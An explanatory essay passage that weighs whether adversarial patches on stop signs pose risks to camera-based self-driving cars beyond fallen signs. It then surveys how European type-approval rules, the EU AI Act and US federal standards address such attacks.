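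The best argument against a special requirement for patches is that an attacker can simply knock the sign over, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* makes this argument and adds that no detector finds every untampered sign. It also questions whether a detector that resists small, invisible changes is worth having if it does worse on ordinary signs.

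Wind knocks signs down at random, but someone with a saw or a patch can pick a fast road with a hidden side street. The more important difference is that people can still read a patched sign. A driver who finds a sign lying on the ground may report it, but a sign with an odd sticker could stay up for months while human drivers stop at it as usual. During that time it could affect every car that uses the vulnerable model, and other people could print the same patch and use it elsewhere. The failures would then be linked, whereas a safety case based on average miss rates treats them as isolated accidents.

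The danger of a patched stop sign depends on what the car does when it detects no sign. If the car has the stop line on its map, or approaches every unfamiliar junction slowly enough to yield, a patch is no worse than a fallen sign. The maker can test this by covering the sign completely. A camera-only car that assumes it has priority when it detects no sign would fail that test, so its maker also needs evidence about patches.

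A vehicle can learn to be careful at an empty roadside where a stop sign has been removed, but a parked car that the detector misses is still in the road. To avoid hitting it, the vehicle needs either a detector that resists the patch or another sensor that can find the obstacle.

### What the law asks for

Under the type-approval system used in Europe, an authority has to approve a vehicle model before its maker can sell it. Gao, whose thesis had the support of RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, looked for adversarial attacks in three sets of these rules:

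| Rule | Main subject | Gao's finding on adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Managing cybersecurity over a vehicle's life | Somewhat limited coverage of attacks on sensors |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | No explicit requirement for robustness to such attacks |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | Not addressed thoroughly |

Gao cites crash data up to January 2023, so these findings describe the rules at about that time. Regulation 155 comes closest to covering patches, because it requires carmakers to assess and manage security risks. An authority could ask how a carmaker had assessed patches, but on Gao's reading the regulation gives little detail about what a good answer would contain. Regulation 157 sets minimum detection ranges for sensors. These matter for stopped vehicles, but a range measured on an ordinary car doesn't show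 how well the sensor would detect a patched one.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, names adversarial examples in Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. But Article 2 exempts AI in products under EU vehicle type-approval law from most of the Act, including Article 15. The Act instead requires the European Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Carmakers would therefore have to produce evidence about patches only if those vehicle rules required it.

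In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a model before it goes on sale. The standards don't include a test of whether a car recognises a stop sign, with or without an adversarial patch. NHTSA can investigate a defect and order a recall, but usually only after crashes or complaints.
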